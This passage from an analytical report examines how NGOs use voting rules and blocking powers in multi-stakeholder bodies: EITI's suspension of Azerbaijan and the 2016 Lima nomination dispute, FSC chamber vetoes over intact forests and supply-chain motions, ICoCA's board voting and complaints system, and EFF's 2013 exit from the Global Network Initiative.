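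Civil society had a harder task here than over Ethiopia, because the board had to agree to suspend Azerbaijan, and a block would have left the country in the EITI. The current voting rule would require at least eight votes from outside civil society, and a board seeking consensus needed even broader agreement. EITI's *Decision on the suspension of Azerbaijan* (2017) cites the part of the Standard that sets deadlines for validation and the consequences of missing them. The list and deadline agreed in October probably led to the suspension, since a member who wanted leniency in March had to argue against the board's own terms. The board also suspended Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and the Solomon Islands at that meeting, which made it harder to claim that it had singled out Azerbaijan.

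NGOs in Azerbaijan gained little. Human Rights Watch's *Azerbaijan Suspended Over Rights Crackdown* (2017) described continued harassment and jailing of activists who called for transparency. Earlier that month Azerbaijan had imprisoned Mehman Huseynov, a popular journalist who exposed high-level corruption. Once the government left the EITI, it no longer had a deadline to meet.

The remaining source of pressure on Azerbaijan was international lenders, which had promised to make their support conditional on EITI's human rights guarantees, according to Eurasianet's *Azerbaijan, Dropping Out of Transparency Initiative, Issues Challenge to Foreign Investors*. But the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development went on preparing a loan for a $40 billion gas pipeline project. APA's *EBRD Pushes On With Azerbaijan Gas Loan* reported that the bank's president, Suma Chakrabarti, criticised EITI's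 decision. The suspension upheld EITI's rules but put less financial pressure on Azerbaijan than it might have if the lenders had acted on those rules.

### Lima: who chooses the voters

The EITI Members' Meeting elects the board every three years from candidates nominated by the constituencies. Until 2016, each constituency nominated exactly as many candidates as it had seats, so the meeting only confirmed them. Publish What You Pay, a coalition of about 800 organisations that campaigns for openness about resource revenue, had coordinated civil society's nominations since 2005.

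For the 2016 election in Lima, a committee convened by the Publish What You Pay coalition nominated five members and five alternates. Half of the committee and three of the ten nominees came from outside the coalition. Another organisation then nominated an eleventh person, arguing that Publish What You Pay should not control civil society's voice. Mines and Communities' *Controversy at EITI's Lima meeting* (2016) linked this nomination to Eric Joyce, a former British MP who chaired a separate NGO on Britain's national group.

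More than 100 civil-society representatives refused to enter the meeting on 23 February unless the organisers removed the extra name. The meeting went ahead without them. Publish What You Pay (2016) called the nomination illegitimate interference in civil society's right to choose its own representatives. Oxfam America accused the secretariat of trying to "parachute" the candidate in. Short, the former chair, rejected this in *What really happened in Lima over the civil society elections*. The articles let constituencies nominate but did not say who belonged to a constituency. EITI's lawyer had advised that only the Members' Meeting could rule on a nomination, so in Short's view the secretariat would have interfered by leaving the name out.

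The two sides also disagree about the rival candidate's withdrawal. Short had persuaded the rival organisation to withdraw its candidate and wrote that Publish What You Pay knew this before it demonstrated outside. Publish What You Pay said the withdrawal came during the meeting, too late for its people to rejoin. The official minutes mention only a last-minute withdrawal, which fits either account. The meeting then elected all ten of the coalition's nominees unopposed, and Fredrik Reinfeldt, a former Swedish prime minister, as chair.

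The protesters had good reason to worry about a contested election. Under the current articles, each constituency has a third of the votes at a Members' Meeting. A resolution needs two thirds of the votes cast, including a third of those cast by each constituency. Countries and companies together hold two thirds, so if that rule governs a contested seat, they could fill it with the support of only a third of civil society. The civil-society block on the board would then depend on members whom most of civil society had rejected.

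Several of civil society's elected members did not sit at the table when the new board first met that week, and civil society used their absence to bargain. Elisa Peter, the incoming director of Publish What You Pay, told the meeting that the board was not established until all three constituencies had confirmed it. She made five requests, including a review of what had happened in Lima and a revision of the articles to protect the independence of nominations.

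Reinfeldt called it "unfortunate" that the Members' Meeting had taken decisions without key people in the room, but would not accept the requests on the spot. Mary Warlick, who represented the United States, said the meeting had made serious procedural errors. Stuart Brooks of Chevron said he had spoken strongly for the five civil-society members, but wanted to discuss the requests later. Peter took this as a commitment to address the problem and invited her colleagues to the table. The constituency ratified the board.

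The protest won a hearing but did not change the coalition's choice of representatives. An independent review of civil society's nomination guidelines followed, according to Publish What You Pay's *Prominent experts to advise on the independent review of civil society guidelines*. The NGOs had more leverage than the Kimberley coalition because Reinfeldt needed a legitimate board, and a board missing one of its three constituencies would not have looked legitimate.

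The current articles let each constituency set its own rules for appointing Members and replace its Members at any time, but which organisations count as civil society can still be disputed. The amendment clause requires the votes of two thirds of the Members present and sets no minimum for each constituency. Unless the ordinary rule for resolutions also applies, countries and companies could remove the group threshold without any civil-society votes if enough of them attended.

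At the same board meeting, EITI's lawyer told members that they took positions as individuals, had to be loyal to decisions they disagreed with, and might have to keep confidential matters even from their constituency. Idrissa, Katende and Nwadishi had described a duty to consult their colleagues and report back on everything the board discussed. A representative who follows the lawyer's advice cannot always do this, which makes choosing the right person even more important.

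### Blocks by other groups

Companies can use the same protections. Publish What You Pay's US coalition filed a complaint against an alternate board member who represented Exxon, and the civil-society members wanted the board to remove that person. The board did not reach consensus, according to the civil-society members' statement on Echo's website. Under the voting rule, five of the six company members could have blocked a removal on their own.

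In October 2021 civil society wanted the board to consider sanctions for companies that failed to meet EITI's standards. Oxfam America's *EITI falters on corporate accountability* reported that the board did not discuss them at its meeting that month. As with new grants at the Global Fund, civil society's power to block decisions did not help it get the board to act.

### Scrutiny and elections in 2025 and 2026

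The current edition of the Standard is from 2023. Civil-society space was on the agenda when the board met in Yerevan in November 2025 (Bartscht 2025, *64th EITI Board Meeting in Yerevan, Armenia*). On 4 February 2026 the board placed Ethiopia under "enhanced scrutiny", according to EITI's list of decisions. It has done the same for Tanzania and Madagascar. The board publishes its decisions and minutes but keeps its working papers internal, so outsiders can learn more about what it decided than about the debate beforehand.

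The board nominated Maria van der Hoeven, a former Dutch economy minister, to succeed Helen Clark as chair for 2026 to 2029. She has also run the International Energy Agency and sat on the board of the oil company TotalEnergies, according to Mediatracnet (2025). The Members' Meeting had to confirm the choice at EITI's global conference, scheduled for 8 and 9 October 2026 in Brussels. Civil society also held nominations for its five seats for the same term.

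In June 2026 the board refused to give Nigeria another 12 months before its next validation, according to ThisDay's *Nigeria Risks EITI Sanction as Board Declines 12-month Validation Extension Request* (2026). All the stakeholder groups in Nigeria had endorsed the request. The board found no exceptional circumstances beyond the country's control, and the secretariat noted that Nigeria had a working national group and an EITI office with more than 100 staff. Local NGOs had to agree before Nigeria could make the request, but the board could still refuse it. The board's power to refuse is a useful safeguard in countries where a government can pressure the NGOs in its national group or fill the group with friendly ones.

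## The Forest Stewardship Council: a veto for each chamber

Half of one chamber can block a decision at the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), while blocking one at EITI takes four of civil society's five votes. FSC dates from 1993, and its early supporters included environmental and social NGOs as well as timber companies. Its label identifies wood and paper from well-managed forests. FSC's members decide what counts as good management, and independent certifiers check whether a forest qualifies. In March 2018 FSC put the certified area at almost 200 million hectares. Governments have no chamber of their own, though state-owned companies can join as businesses.

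### How a motion passes

The General Assembly of members is FSC's highest authority. Members may be organisations or individuals, and each belongs to one of three chambers. Conservation groups join the environmental chamber. Unions, Indigenous organisations and development NGOs join the social chamber. Companies, trade associations and certifiers join the economic chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, according to FSC's *Statuts* (2026), the French edition of its current statutes. Within each chamber, the votes are split equally between members from the global North and members from the global South.

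With one vote per registrant instead of this weighting, the economic chamber could have outvoted the other two together at the 2017 assembly in Vancouver. It made up 37% of those registered, compared with 17% for the environmental chamber and 15% for the social chamber, according to *Compte-rendu AG FSC 2017* (2017), a report by the tropical timber trade association ATIBT.

A motion needs a simple majority in every chamber and two thirds of the votes overall. Members holding more than half of each chamber's voting power must also be present. Abstentions count towards that quorum but not towards the result. FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025* (2025) sets out the same rule and describes it as consensus, meaning "the absence of sustained opposition". In the Kimberley Process, by contrast, a single government's objection prevents consensus.

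Suppose each chamber casts 300 votes. The social and economic chambers support a motion unanimously, and the environmental chamber splits 150 to 150. The motion gets 750 of the 900 votes, or 83%, but fails because it lacks a majority in the environmental chamber. The northern environmental groups could block a motion on their own by all voting against it, and so could the southern ones.

The veto belongs to the chamber, so a single NGO must persuade other members before using it. Who sits in the chamber therefore matters, as it did in EITI's dispute over nominations in Lima. FSC's board assigns applicants to chambers under a written protocol. Each applicant needs letters of support from two members. If another member challenges an application, the assembly votes on it.

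A chamber can also stop the voting by walking out. At the 2014 assembly in Seville, members rejected a motion to tie FSC's rules more closely to the International Labour Organization's conventions. Members of the social chamber then walked out, leaving the meeting without a quorum until they returned, according to Preferred by Nature's *FSC General Assembly 2014* (2014). Kim Carstensen, FSC's director general, promised to keep workers' rights on the agenda, and the assembly later passed motions on smallholders and Indigenous peoples. Under the current statutes, a longer walkout would achieve less because the unfinished business would go to a postal or electronic ballot within two months. That ballot has no quorum, so members who stay away have no say in the result.

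### Intact forests: the rule of 2014

The environmental groups' best-known victory also came in Seville. Greenpeace International proposed Motion 65 to protect intact forest landscapes, which are large areas of forest without roads or other major infrastructure. The motion passed with more than 90% of the vote, according to Mongabay (2014). FSC US's *Debrief of FSC General Assembly 2014* (2014) reports strong support from all three chambers and credits Greenpeace's willingness to compromise.

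A timber company from the economic chamber was among the seconders of the text, which FSC published as *High Conservation Value 2 (HCV2)* (2014). Under the text, the groups that write FSC's national standards were to protect the vast majority of intact forest landscapes in certified forests. It also allowed limited development in the core areas if this brought clear, long-term conservation and social benefits.

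The most important part was a deadline. Where no new standard was in force by the end of 2016, certified companies would have to protect a core area covering at least 80% of the intact forest landscape within each forest they managed. Greenpeace had thus changed what would happen without an agreement. Companies had gained from delay before 2016, but afterwards anyone who wanted a weaker rule needed a majority in the environmental chamber.

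According to ATIBT, talks on how to apply the rule in the Congo Basin produced no position that all three chambers could accept. In 2017 ATIBT proposed a study of whether companies could afford the rule. Members from several regions rewrote the motion with WWF and Greenpeace, and the version that passed called for regional assessments of environmental and social effects as well as economic ones. In Eco-Business' *Greenpeace International ends its Forest Stewardship Council membership*, Grant Rosoman of Greenpeace said that certified companies were still logging intact landscapes almost four years after the vote on the rule.

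### Intact forests: the reversal of 2025

More than 700 people took part in the assembly two regular sessions later, in Panama from 26 to 31 October 2025, and members voted on 36 motions, according to FSC (2025). Motion 45, which passed, replaced the fixed threshold with rules based on conservation outcomes. ATIBT's *FSC GA* (2025) reported that the motion won an overwhelming majority and that timber companies had complained that some of them would have to protect more than half of their concessions.

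Joeri Zwerts, a biologist at Utrecht University and an individual member of the environmental chamber, proposed the motion. Under it, FSC will write guidelines with Indigenous peoples and local communities for logging in intact landscapes, monitor the wildlife there, and act if the results are bad. Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests* overstates the old policy by describing it as a ban on logging in these landscapes under the FSC label. The 2014 default protected at least 80% of each area.

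Zwerts argued that governments had already set these forests aside for logging, and that if certified companies could not work there, uncertified companies or illegal loggers would. This argument depends on evidence that someone else would take over a given concession, and it hardly applies to forests too remote to attract another company. Rosoman had taken the opposite view in 2018, saying that nobody should log these landscapes.

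The motion needed a majority in the environmental chamber, so companies did not impose it. But certification is voluntary, which gave companies leverage. The environmental groups could have vetoed the change and kept the 80% rule, but they could not make companies log under it. Zwerts said it became clear at the assembly that FSC would quickly lose all relevance in the Amazon without the change.

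### What the companies blocked

The environmental groups suffered their clearest defeats at the 2017 assembly. The table shows the percentage of votes in favour of seven motions, according to FSC's *Report on Result of Motions voted on at the 2017 General Assembly* (2017).

| Motion | Overall | Economic | Environmental | Social | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous cultural landscapes (38) | 78.4 | 47.5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | Failed |
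| Digital maps of certified forests (25) | 73.9 | 41.8 | 95.7 | 84.2 | Failed |
| Humane treatment of animals (27) | 69.0 | 35.0 | 91.5 | 80.6 | Failed |
| Strategy for forest restoration (19) | 67.5 | 33.5 | 72.5 | 96.4 | Failed |
| More influence on government policy (30) | 64.1 | 55.5 | 56.7 | 80.0 | Failed |
| Integrity of certification assessments (61) | 83.0 | 65.2 | 92.5 | 91.2 | Passed |
| Separate Indigenous chamber (3) | 27.1 | 6.6 | 14.2 | 60.5 | Failed |

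The first four motions won two thirds of the votes overall and failed only because they lacked a majority in the economic chamber. The motion on government policy won a majority in every chamber but fell short of two thirds overall.

The motion on maps mattered most to the groups that check on loggers. It would have published the digital boundaries of certified forests and of the most valuable conservation areas inside them, so that anyone could compare them with satellite images. Opponents with about 19% of the total vote stopped it. Carstensen later said that certificate holders worried about how campaigners would use the maps, but agreed that FSC had to find a way to publish them.

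A subject blocked in one vote could still return in another form. The 2017 assembly passed a separate motion in support of Indigenous cultural landscapes by a show of cards. Progress on traceability took longer. At the 2022 assembly in Bali, members voted on a system to track volumes of wood through the supply chain, which would make it harder to pass off uncertified wood as certified. It won 74% overall and 90% in the environmental chamber, but the economic chamber rejected it by 54 to 46, according to Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*. In 2025 the companies shifted their position, and the assembly passed a roadmap for a digital system to control volumes, though not the system itself.

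Earthsight, a British group that investigates illegal logging, counted two other proposals in Bali as industry vetoes. The economic chamber did veto the first, which would have stopped companies that handled no FSC wood from advertising a certificate to trade in it. That proposal won 69% overall, but 74% of the economic chamber opposed it. The second asked for a change of culture at FSC's headquarters. The economic chamber opposed it too, but with 52% overall it would have failed the two-thirds test anyway.

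### How the NGOs used their own veto

FSC published figures by chamber for sixteen ballots in 2017, and the environmental chamber did not overturn a two-thirds majority on its own in any of them. Its veto may still have kept some motions from reaching a vote. Members withdrew 31 of the 71 motions submitted that year, 22 of them at the assembly, and some proposers probably withdrew because they expected to lose a chamber, though the results do not include their reasons.

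The clearest recorded case of NGOs blocking a motion came in Bali, and it protected the NGOs themselves. In 2021 Earthsight and 33 other groups had written an open letter to demand reform, saying that the timber industry was drowning out environmental voices. A member of FSC's board then proposed changing the rules for expelling members, which Earthsight saw as a way to remove the letter's signatories. According to Earthsight's report, 73% of the economic chamber supported the motion, but the social and environmental chambers rejected it.

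The assembly took up the subject again in 2025, when it passed a motion to strengthen the code of conduct for members. Under the current statutes, a proven breach of the code can be grounds for expulsion, because it can count as evidence that a member does not sincerely support FSC. Members lose their rights in the assembly during the proceedings. If the member objects, the assembly makes the final decision, and either NGO chamber can still block an expulsion if the ordinary voting rule applies.

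The environmental chamber did not always vote as other environmentalists wanted. In Bali the board proposed moving the cut-off date for plantations on cleared forest from 1994 to 2020. This would allow companies that had cleared natural forest between those years to qualify for certification, and supporters hoped it would make them compensate the communities they had harmed. The Rainforest Action Network campaigned against the change, warning that it would let in pulp companies responsible for large-scale clearance in Indonesia. The proposal passed with 90% of the environmental chamber in favour, a larger share than in the economic chamber.

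Environmental NGOs were also unwilling to share their power with affected communities in 2017. Indigenous organisations sit in the social chamber, where 60% of the votes supported giving them their own chamber, but the environmental chamber voted 86% against. A new chamber with equal weight would have reduced each existing chamber's share of the votes from a third to a quarter and given Indigenous members a veto. The idea came up again in 2025 but is not on FSC's list of motions that passed.

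### Fern leaves

Fern, an NGO that monitors the European Union's impact on forests, gave up its FSC membership in June 2011. It had raised concerns about enforcement in 2008, when it joined Greenpeace, the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation and three other organisations, including companies, in asking FSC for better work from certifiers, a better complaints system and changes to "controlled wood", which is uncertified wood that companies may mix into some labelled products, according to Preferred by Nature (2011). In 2009 Fern complained that FSC was certifying plantations and forest operations that did not meet its own criteria, according to World Rainforest Movement's *FSC continues to lose credibility*.

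Fern's decisive reason for leaving, however, was carbon offsetting, in which a polluter pays for carbon savings elsewhere. In its exit statement, Fern said that progress on the 2008 demands had been insufficient and that FSC would inevitably keep aligning itself with offset standards. Fern could not reconcile this with its own work. A veto would have helped only if the assembly voted on the matter and Fern persuaded at least half of its chamber. FSC replied that it remained committed to dialogue with Fern. Members were still arguing about offsets in 2025, when a motion to review FSC's role in offset markets was not listed among those that passed.

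Greenpeace signed the same demands in 2008 but stayed. Rosoman told Preferred by Nature, "We don't want to walk away and fight from the outside". The Swedish group left FSC's Swedish branch in 2010 over "greenwashing" but continued to support the international body.

The 2011 assembly, held a few weeks after Fern left, tested this strategy. Greenpeace proposed giving outsiders access to full audit reports, except for confidential parts, and included a concession meant to win over the economic chamber. The members rejected the proposal. In 2014 the assembly did pass a motion for more consistent and open reporting of audits, which gave Greenpeace some reason to keep trying.

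### Greenpeace International leaves

Greenpeace International announced on 26 March 2018 that it would not renew its membership, five months after the economic chamber had blocked the maps. It did not object to the voting system, and its *Statement on Forest Certification and Guidance for Companies and Consumers* (2018) called FSC's governance model "admirable". Greenpeace objected that certifiers applied the rules unevenly and that certification often fell short where corruption was high and civil society weak. It also wanted FSC to protect more forest outright and to publish maps of certified forests and of the areas that supply controlled wood.

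Greenpeace had also been handing decisions to its national offices, and FSC US's *Statement about Greenpeace International* (2018) presented the exit as part of that change. Offices in Canada, China, New Zealand and the United States kept their membership. The change explains how Greenpeace International could leave while those offices stayed, but it doesn't address the complaints.

Renewable Carbon News' *FSC responses to Greenpeace International statement* (2018) reproduces FSC's fuller reply. FSC argued that the same principles applied in every country, that riskier forests faced more frequent audits and that an accreditation body, ASI, supervised the certifiers. It said certified companies already had to publish details of their management plans. Most of this describes the rules, whereas Greenpeace had complained about what happened when auditors applied them. FSC gave no figures in the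 reply on how often certifiers had failed.

The two sides also disagreed about Korindo, a South Korean company that the campaign group Mighty Earth accused of clearing about 300 square kilometres of Indonesian rainforest for oil palm. Carstensen said that FSC had systems to deal with poor performers. Rosoman pointed out that the complaint had come from an NGO, because FSC did not screen such companies itself. Both expected the exit to change little. Greenpeace would go back to being an outside watchdog, which Rosoman called "the more classic" role.

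### Who controls the auditors

Certifiers are private firms paid by the companies they inspect, so a strict certifier risks losing clients to a lenient one. NGOs have long regarded this as one of FSC's worst flaws. The 2017 motion on the integrity of certification assessments, which was meant to address it, passed with 83% of the vote, including 65% of the economic chamber.

FSC then commissioned a report, which acknowledged that the payment system threatened the integrity of certification and recommended more research into how widespread the problem was. According to Earthsight, which saw the report, FSC presented it at a virtual meeting in 2021 and said that a new payment system might attract few users and raise the cost of certification. The discussion ended without a solution. The old system continued without a veto, even though the NGOs had won the vote in all three chambers.

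Later attempts to win stronger commitments failed in the assembly. A motion for more frequent audits by better-trained auditors, to check that companies respected Indigenous peoples' rights, did not pass at the 2021–22 assembly, according to FSC's *Motions Outcome*. In 2025 members proposed motions on the integrity of certification, the expertise and accountability of auditors, and the handling of complaints against companies. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists all three as tabled, but none is on FSC's list of motions that passed.

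A fourth motion that year aimed to protect the integrity of the system under which companies repair past damage before they can be certified. Purwadi Soeprihanto, secretary-general of Indonesia's association of forest concession holders, opposed it in *Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress* (2025), urging members not to add requirements that would hinder a system that was already working. The motion did not make the list either.

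The chamber system helps explain this pattern. Certifiers belong to the economic chamber, alongside the companies that pay them, so any motion to change how they work needs a majority in that chamber. The statutes bar certifiers from the board, where each chamber has four of the twelve seats, but not from the assembly. The environmental chamber can use its veto to stop the members from lowering a standard, but not to make a certifier refuse a client or to make FSC's staff finish a reform.

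### What changed in the forests

The best evidence that certification helps is a 2024 *Nature* study by Zwerts, which found that FSC certification in Gabon and the Republic of Congo benefited large mammals such as gorillas and elephants. Zwerts later proposed the motion that loosened the rule on intact forests, but the study predates the vote and concerns certification as a whole.

FSC also cites a 2014 study by the Center for International Forestry Research, which compared certified and uncertified concessions in the Congo Basin. By Carstensen's account, people in the certified concessions did better on every indicator of health, education, water and sanitation. In Malaysia, researchers found that many threatened mammals occupied larger areas in Deramakot, a certified forest, than elsewhere. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, so some of these differences may predate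 it.

The NGOs can take some credit for these results, because they helped write the standards and could have blocked weaker ones. But the studies compare certified forests with other forests, not one FSC rule with another, so they do not show how much forest the 80% rule saved between 2017 and 2025 or whether it drove some companies out of the scheme.

Greenpeace had just left the FSC and was critical of it, but it still recommended wood labelled "FSC 100%" as the best option when recycled or reclaimed material was unavailable. It advised against the rival PEFC label, saying that PEFC schemes mainly served the timber industry. It also warned large buyers about "FSC Mix" products and told them to investigate for themselves where their wood came from.

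## Security contractors and internet surveillance: seats where information is secret

Logging leaves evidence that outsiders can find, so Greenpeace could tell timber buyers to investigate their own suppliers. An NGO has a harder time checking a company whose work involves state secrets, even if the two sit on the same board. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) brings NGOs together with private security companies, many of which work in conflict zones and for governments. The Global Network Initiative brings NGOs together with internet companies, which let independent assessors examine how they respond to government demands for user data or content removal.

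### A code for private guards

In September 2007 guards from the American company Blackwater killed Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. The occupying authorities had given American contractors immunity in Iraq, and flaws in the investigation cast doubt on whether any court would try the guards. The Swiss government later brought together governments, security companies and NGOs to write a code of conduct, which they finished in 2010. The code allows guards to use force only to defend themselves or others, and requires companies to vet their staff and handle complaints.

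At first a company could sign the code by sending the Swiss government a letter, and 708 companies had done so by 2013. Nobody checked whether they followed the code. Buzatu's insider account of the negotiations, *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers* (2015), reports complaints from every side that companies were getting a kind of licence without having to prove anything.

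In an early argument over the code's scope, the NGOs wanted it to apply broadly, while the companies wanted to limit it to "complex environments", where war, unrest or disaster has badly weakened the rule of law. The companies prevailed, according to *Certifying Private Security Companies* (MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt, 2019), a study by two academics who had contributed to the drafting.

NGOs did better when the same groups designed a body to enforce the code. The first draft of its charter, in January 2012, allowed only companies to be members. A year later, the draft also gave governments and NGOs membership and votes. Negotiators also argued about which NGOs to admit. The first draft would have required the approval of three of the four NGO board members, which many people thought too subjective. Under the final text, an NGO needs a record of promoting human rights or the rule of law,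 and must be independent of companies and governments, including in its funding.

NGOs still had doubts. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil Society Statement on the Articles of Association* lists five conditions for treating the code as credible, including that the articles leave no key issue for later, offer victims a real remedy and serve as a step towards regulation by law. The articles that negotiators adopted in February 2013 did not meet the first of these, because they left the detailed procedures for certification, monitoring and complaints to a future board. *ICoCA Launch Marks Significant Step to Improve Private Security Contractor Oversight*, by Human Rights First, an American NGO that had taken part in the talks, nevertheless calls the association's launch that September a significant step.

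### Eight votes, with two from each group

The voting rule came from the committee that designed the association, which had three members each from governments, companies and NGOs. The committee's own rules favoured consensus but allowed votes on substantive matters. To pass, a proposal needed the support of two thirds of those present and at least one member of each group. Participants called this the "Dutton majority", after the Australian official who suggested it. The committee never used it. Buzatu writes that the threat of such a vote pushed members to keep negotiating until they agreed, sometimes after long and contentious arguments.

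ICoCA's *Articles of Association* gives the board twelve directors, four from each of three groups. A decision needs eight votes, including at least two from each group. Three of the four civil-society directors can therefore block a decision that the other nine directors support. Any five directors can also block a decision.

If the four civil-society directors vote together and the other eight vote at random, a proposal that the four oppose always fails. One they support passes if at least two governments and two companies vote yes, which happens in 121 of the 256 possible combinations of the other eight votes. The four therefore decide the outcome 47% of the time, somewhat less often than civil society does at EITI but far more often than it does at the Global Fund. The companies and the governments each have the same power as civil society.

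The full membership votes on the most important rules at a general assembly, where the three groups count separately.

| Decision | Votes needed | What civil society needs to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary board decision | 8 of 12 directors, with 2 from each group | 3 of its 4 directors |
| New procedure for certification, monitoring or complaints | The board, then a majority of members present in each group | 3 of its 4 directors, or half of the NGOs present |
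| Change to the code or the articles | The board, then two thirds of members present in each group | 3 of its 4 directors, or more than a third of the NGOs present |
| Election of a civil-society director | A majority of the NGOs present | Not applicable, because only NGOs vote |

Counting votes by group matters because companies are much more numerous. In its annual report, ICoCA (2025) counted 60 NGOs, 8 governments and 177 companies, 70 of them affiliates with a lower status. Even without the affiliates, the companies could outvote everyone else if the association added up individual votes.

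The board's recent minutes show no blocked votes. ICoCA (2026) records that in November 2025 the directors approved the previous minutes and changed "policy" to "policies" in the code. Disagreements probably surface before anyone asks for a vote, as on the committee that invented the rule, and the minutes rarely identify the director who raised a concern. The block's effect is easier to see in the rules the three groups negotiated.

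### Certification by private auditors

A security company seeking ICoCA certification first hires an accredited auditing firm to certify it against an outside management standard, such as ISO 18788. It then applies to ICoCA, which accepts the auditor's certificate and checks only the points in the code that the standard does not cover.

The NGOs in the original talks had not expected ICoCA's certificate to depend on a commercial one. Companies and governments objected to "duplication", and the groups took almost two years to agree on a procedure. Despite objections from some governments and companies, the board found gaps between the standards and the code, so applicants had to give ICoCA more information about human rights, including how they assess the risks to people affected by their work.

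The NGOs' power to block probably helped them win the extra information, since the procedure needed the support of at least two of their directors and a majority of their members. But the companies could also refuse a stricter system. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt found that stakeholders had discouraged ICoCA from examining whether the auditors were competent or whether companies kept meeting the standards.

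Their study also shows that much of the evidence is confidential. Auditing firms treat their methods as trade secrets, and companies do not have to publish the results. ICoCA's staff can read its members' audit reports but may not publish them, and they cannot see how the auditors reached their conclusions. The two researchers therefore examined the websites of the 16 companies that had ICoCA certification in 2018.

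None of the 16 met every human rights requirement the researchers looked for, and one met none. Two had no public way for outsiders, such as local residents, to complain. Seven offered a way to complain but did not explain the process. Some companies had removed documents they used to publish, and one link to a complaints page had not worked for at least eight months.

The website requirements were the simplest to meet and to check, yet the auditors had let companies that failed them keep their certificates. These failures do not prove that guards behave badly, but they make it harder to trust the parts of an audit that outsiders cannot see. They also weaken the claim that NGOs on the board make certification reliable, because the directors depend on the same auditors as everyone else.

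### Complaints and inspections

The complaints procedure sends most victims back to the company. A complaint must describe specific conduct that would break the code and must allege harm to the person complaining. ICoCA's staff then tell that person where to seek a remedy, which may be the company's own grievance procedure. If the person says the company's procedure is unfair or inaccessible, the staff review it, and the board can recommend changes or mediation.

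ICoCA cannot order a company to pay compensation. The negotiators considered binding arbitration but rejected it because it was too expensive and complicated and might interfere with local investigations. If a company refuses to cooperate in good faith, the board can suspend or expel it. Doing so appears to require the usual eight votes, including two from company directors. The articles also require the board to have directors step aside when they have a conflict of interest, a safeguard that the Kimberley Process lacks.

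Expulsion from ICoCA can be a serious penalty. Swiss law, for example, requires companies that provide security abroad from Switzerland to join, and the UN's 2012 guidelines require the armed security companies it hires to be members. But by early 2019, ICoCA had not suspended any member for breaking the code. It lists one termination in 2025, for a reason other than failing to cooperate or to submit the annual self-assessment.

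The same page reports 57 complaints since the association began operating, 23 of them against member companies. Only 19 alleged a breach of the code, and 14 of those came in 2025. The annual report for the twelve months to October 2025 counts nine complaints and excludes nine others because they did not concern security companies. Both totals are low for an association whose member companies work in about 100 countries. This may be partly because the companies behave well and partly because people do not know about the complaints system. Some companies accepted complaints only in English, or only in writing to a head office in another country.

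The rules on inspections are more favourable to NGOs. Any member, including an NGO, may ask for a field review of a company's operations, and the executive director may start one "unless the Board decides otherwise". Stopping a review therefore takes a board decision, which three civil-society directors can block. A Kimberley review, by contrast, needs the host government's consent.

ICoCA did not carry out its first field review until December 2024, eleven years after its launch. UN human rights experts had written in April 2024 about alleged abuses at North Mara, a gold mine in Tanzania run by the Canadian company Barrick, where a certified company provided security. ICoCA's team spoke to guards, managers, police, NGOs and local residents. It found no credible evidence that the security company had taken part in abuses.

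The review did not investigate the police or other public forces, so it could clear the contractor without establishing who, if anyone, had committed the alleged abuses. ICoCA gave its detailed report and recommendations to Barrick and the security company, and the account in its annual report does not name the contractor. Readers have to trust the team's judgement, although the range of people it interviewed is a good reason to take the findings seriously.

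Secrecy can still limit what ICoCA learns. Its articles require members to provide information about a complaint only as far as the law and their contracts allow. A company that guards a military site could therefore cite a secrecy clause in its contract to withhold information, and the civil-society directors cannot override it.

### The association in 2025 and 2026

All four civil-society seats were filled in October 2025, while one of the four government seats was empty. All four civil-society directors attended the May 2025 board meeting, according to the minutes (ICoCA, 2025). Few, if any, NGOs had left the association, and two joined during the year, bringing the total to 60 in 25 countries.

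The board could not take decisions at its April 2026 meeting because fewer than two company directors with voting rights were present. The chair requires at least two directors from each group to attend before a meeting can take decisions. The meeting went ahead, but the directors had to confirm their approval of earlier minutes by email (ICoCA, 2026). A boycott by three civil-society directors would have the same effect.

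The April meeting also covered who may become an observer. ICoCA had 82 observers in October 2025, including large companies that hire guards, and a client's application had raised concerns on the board. The articles require observers to have "demonstrated support" for the code's principles but do not define the phrase. The civil-society group and ICoCA's staff discussed making the requirement stricter, for instance by checking whether a client's purchasing rules mention ICoCA. The board postponed the question.

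By then ICoCA had 189 companies and ten member governments, after Belize and Panama joined. Its finances were weaker than its growth suggests. In 2024 it received CHF 1.76 million, about 54% from governments and 39% from company fees, but spent CHF 2.02 million. The US contribution fell by almost half, and ICoCA's reserves fell from CHF 502,000 to CHF 236,000. A right to request a field review is worth less if the association cannot afford to carry it out.

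A new EU-funded project may help the NGOs more directly. ICoCA launched it in August 2025 with the Swiss NGO TRIAL International and NGOs in six countries, including Iraq, Colombia and Mozambique. Over three years, the partners will document abuses linked to companies' use of private guards. This gives the civil-society group evidence that does not depend on company reports or private audits.

### What internet companies could not say

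The Global Network Initiative began after human rights groups criticised internet companies over China. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities data about the journalist Shi Tao that led to his conviction, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. After months of negotiation, companies, NGOs, investors and academics founded the initiative in 2008. They share its board under an independent chair. Yahoo, Microsoft, Google and Facebook were members by 2013.

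Independent assessors examine a company's policies on privacy and free expression and how it applies them. The board then judges whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow the initiative's principles. In confidential meetings, NGOs tell companies about the dangers vulnerable users face, and companies are supposed to be frank about how well their systems protect those users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco and a founding member, considered this collaboration on honest audits the most important part of the initiative's work.

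In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had taken from the agency. They described PRISM, a programme that collected users' communications from companies including Microsoft, Yahoo, Google and Facebook, and BULLRUN, an effort to defeat encryption. Most of the government's demands came with gag orders that prevented companies from acknowledging them, according to Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*. EFF had belonged to the Global Network Initiative with some of these companies for five years, but the extent of the government's interference with their security came to light only through the leak.

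### EFF leaves

EFF resigned on 10 October 2013. EFF (2013) wrote in its resignation letter that companies were "unable even to talk about secret orders" from the US and other governments. It would therefore no longer sign joint statements that relied on shared knowledge of the companies' products or internal processes. EFF objected that the companies might have to make serious compromises that the other members could not know about, but it did not accuse them of lying.

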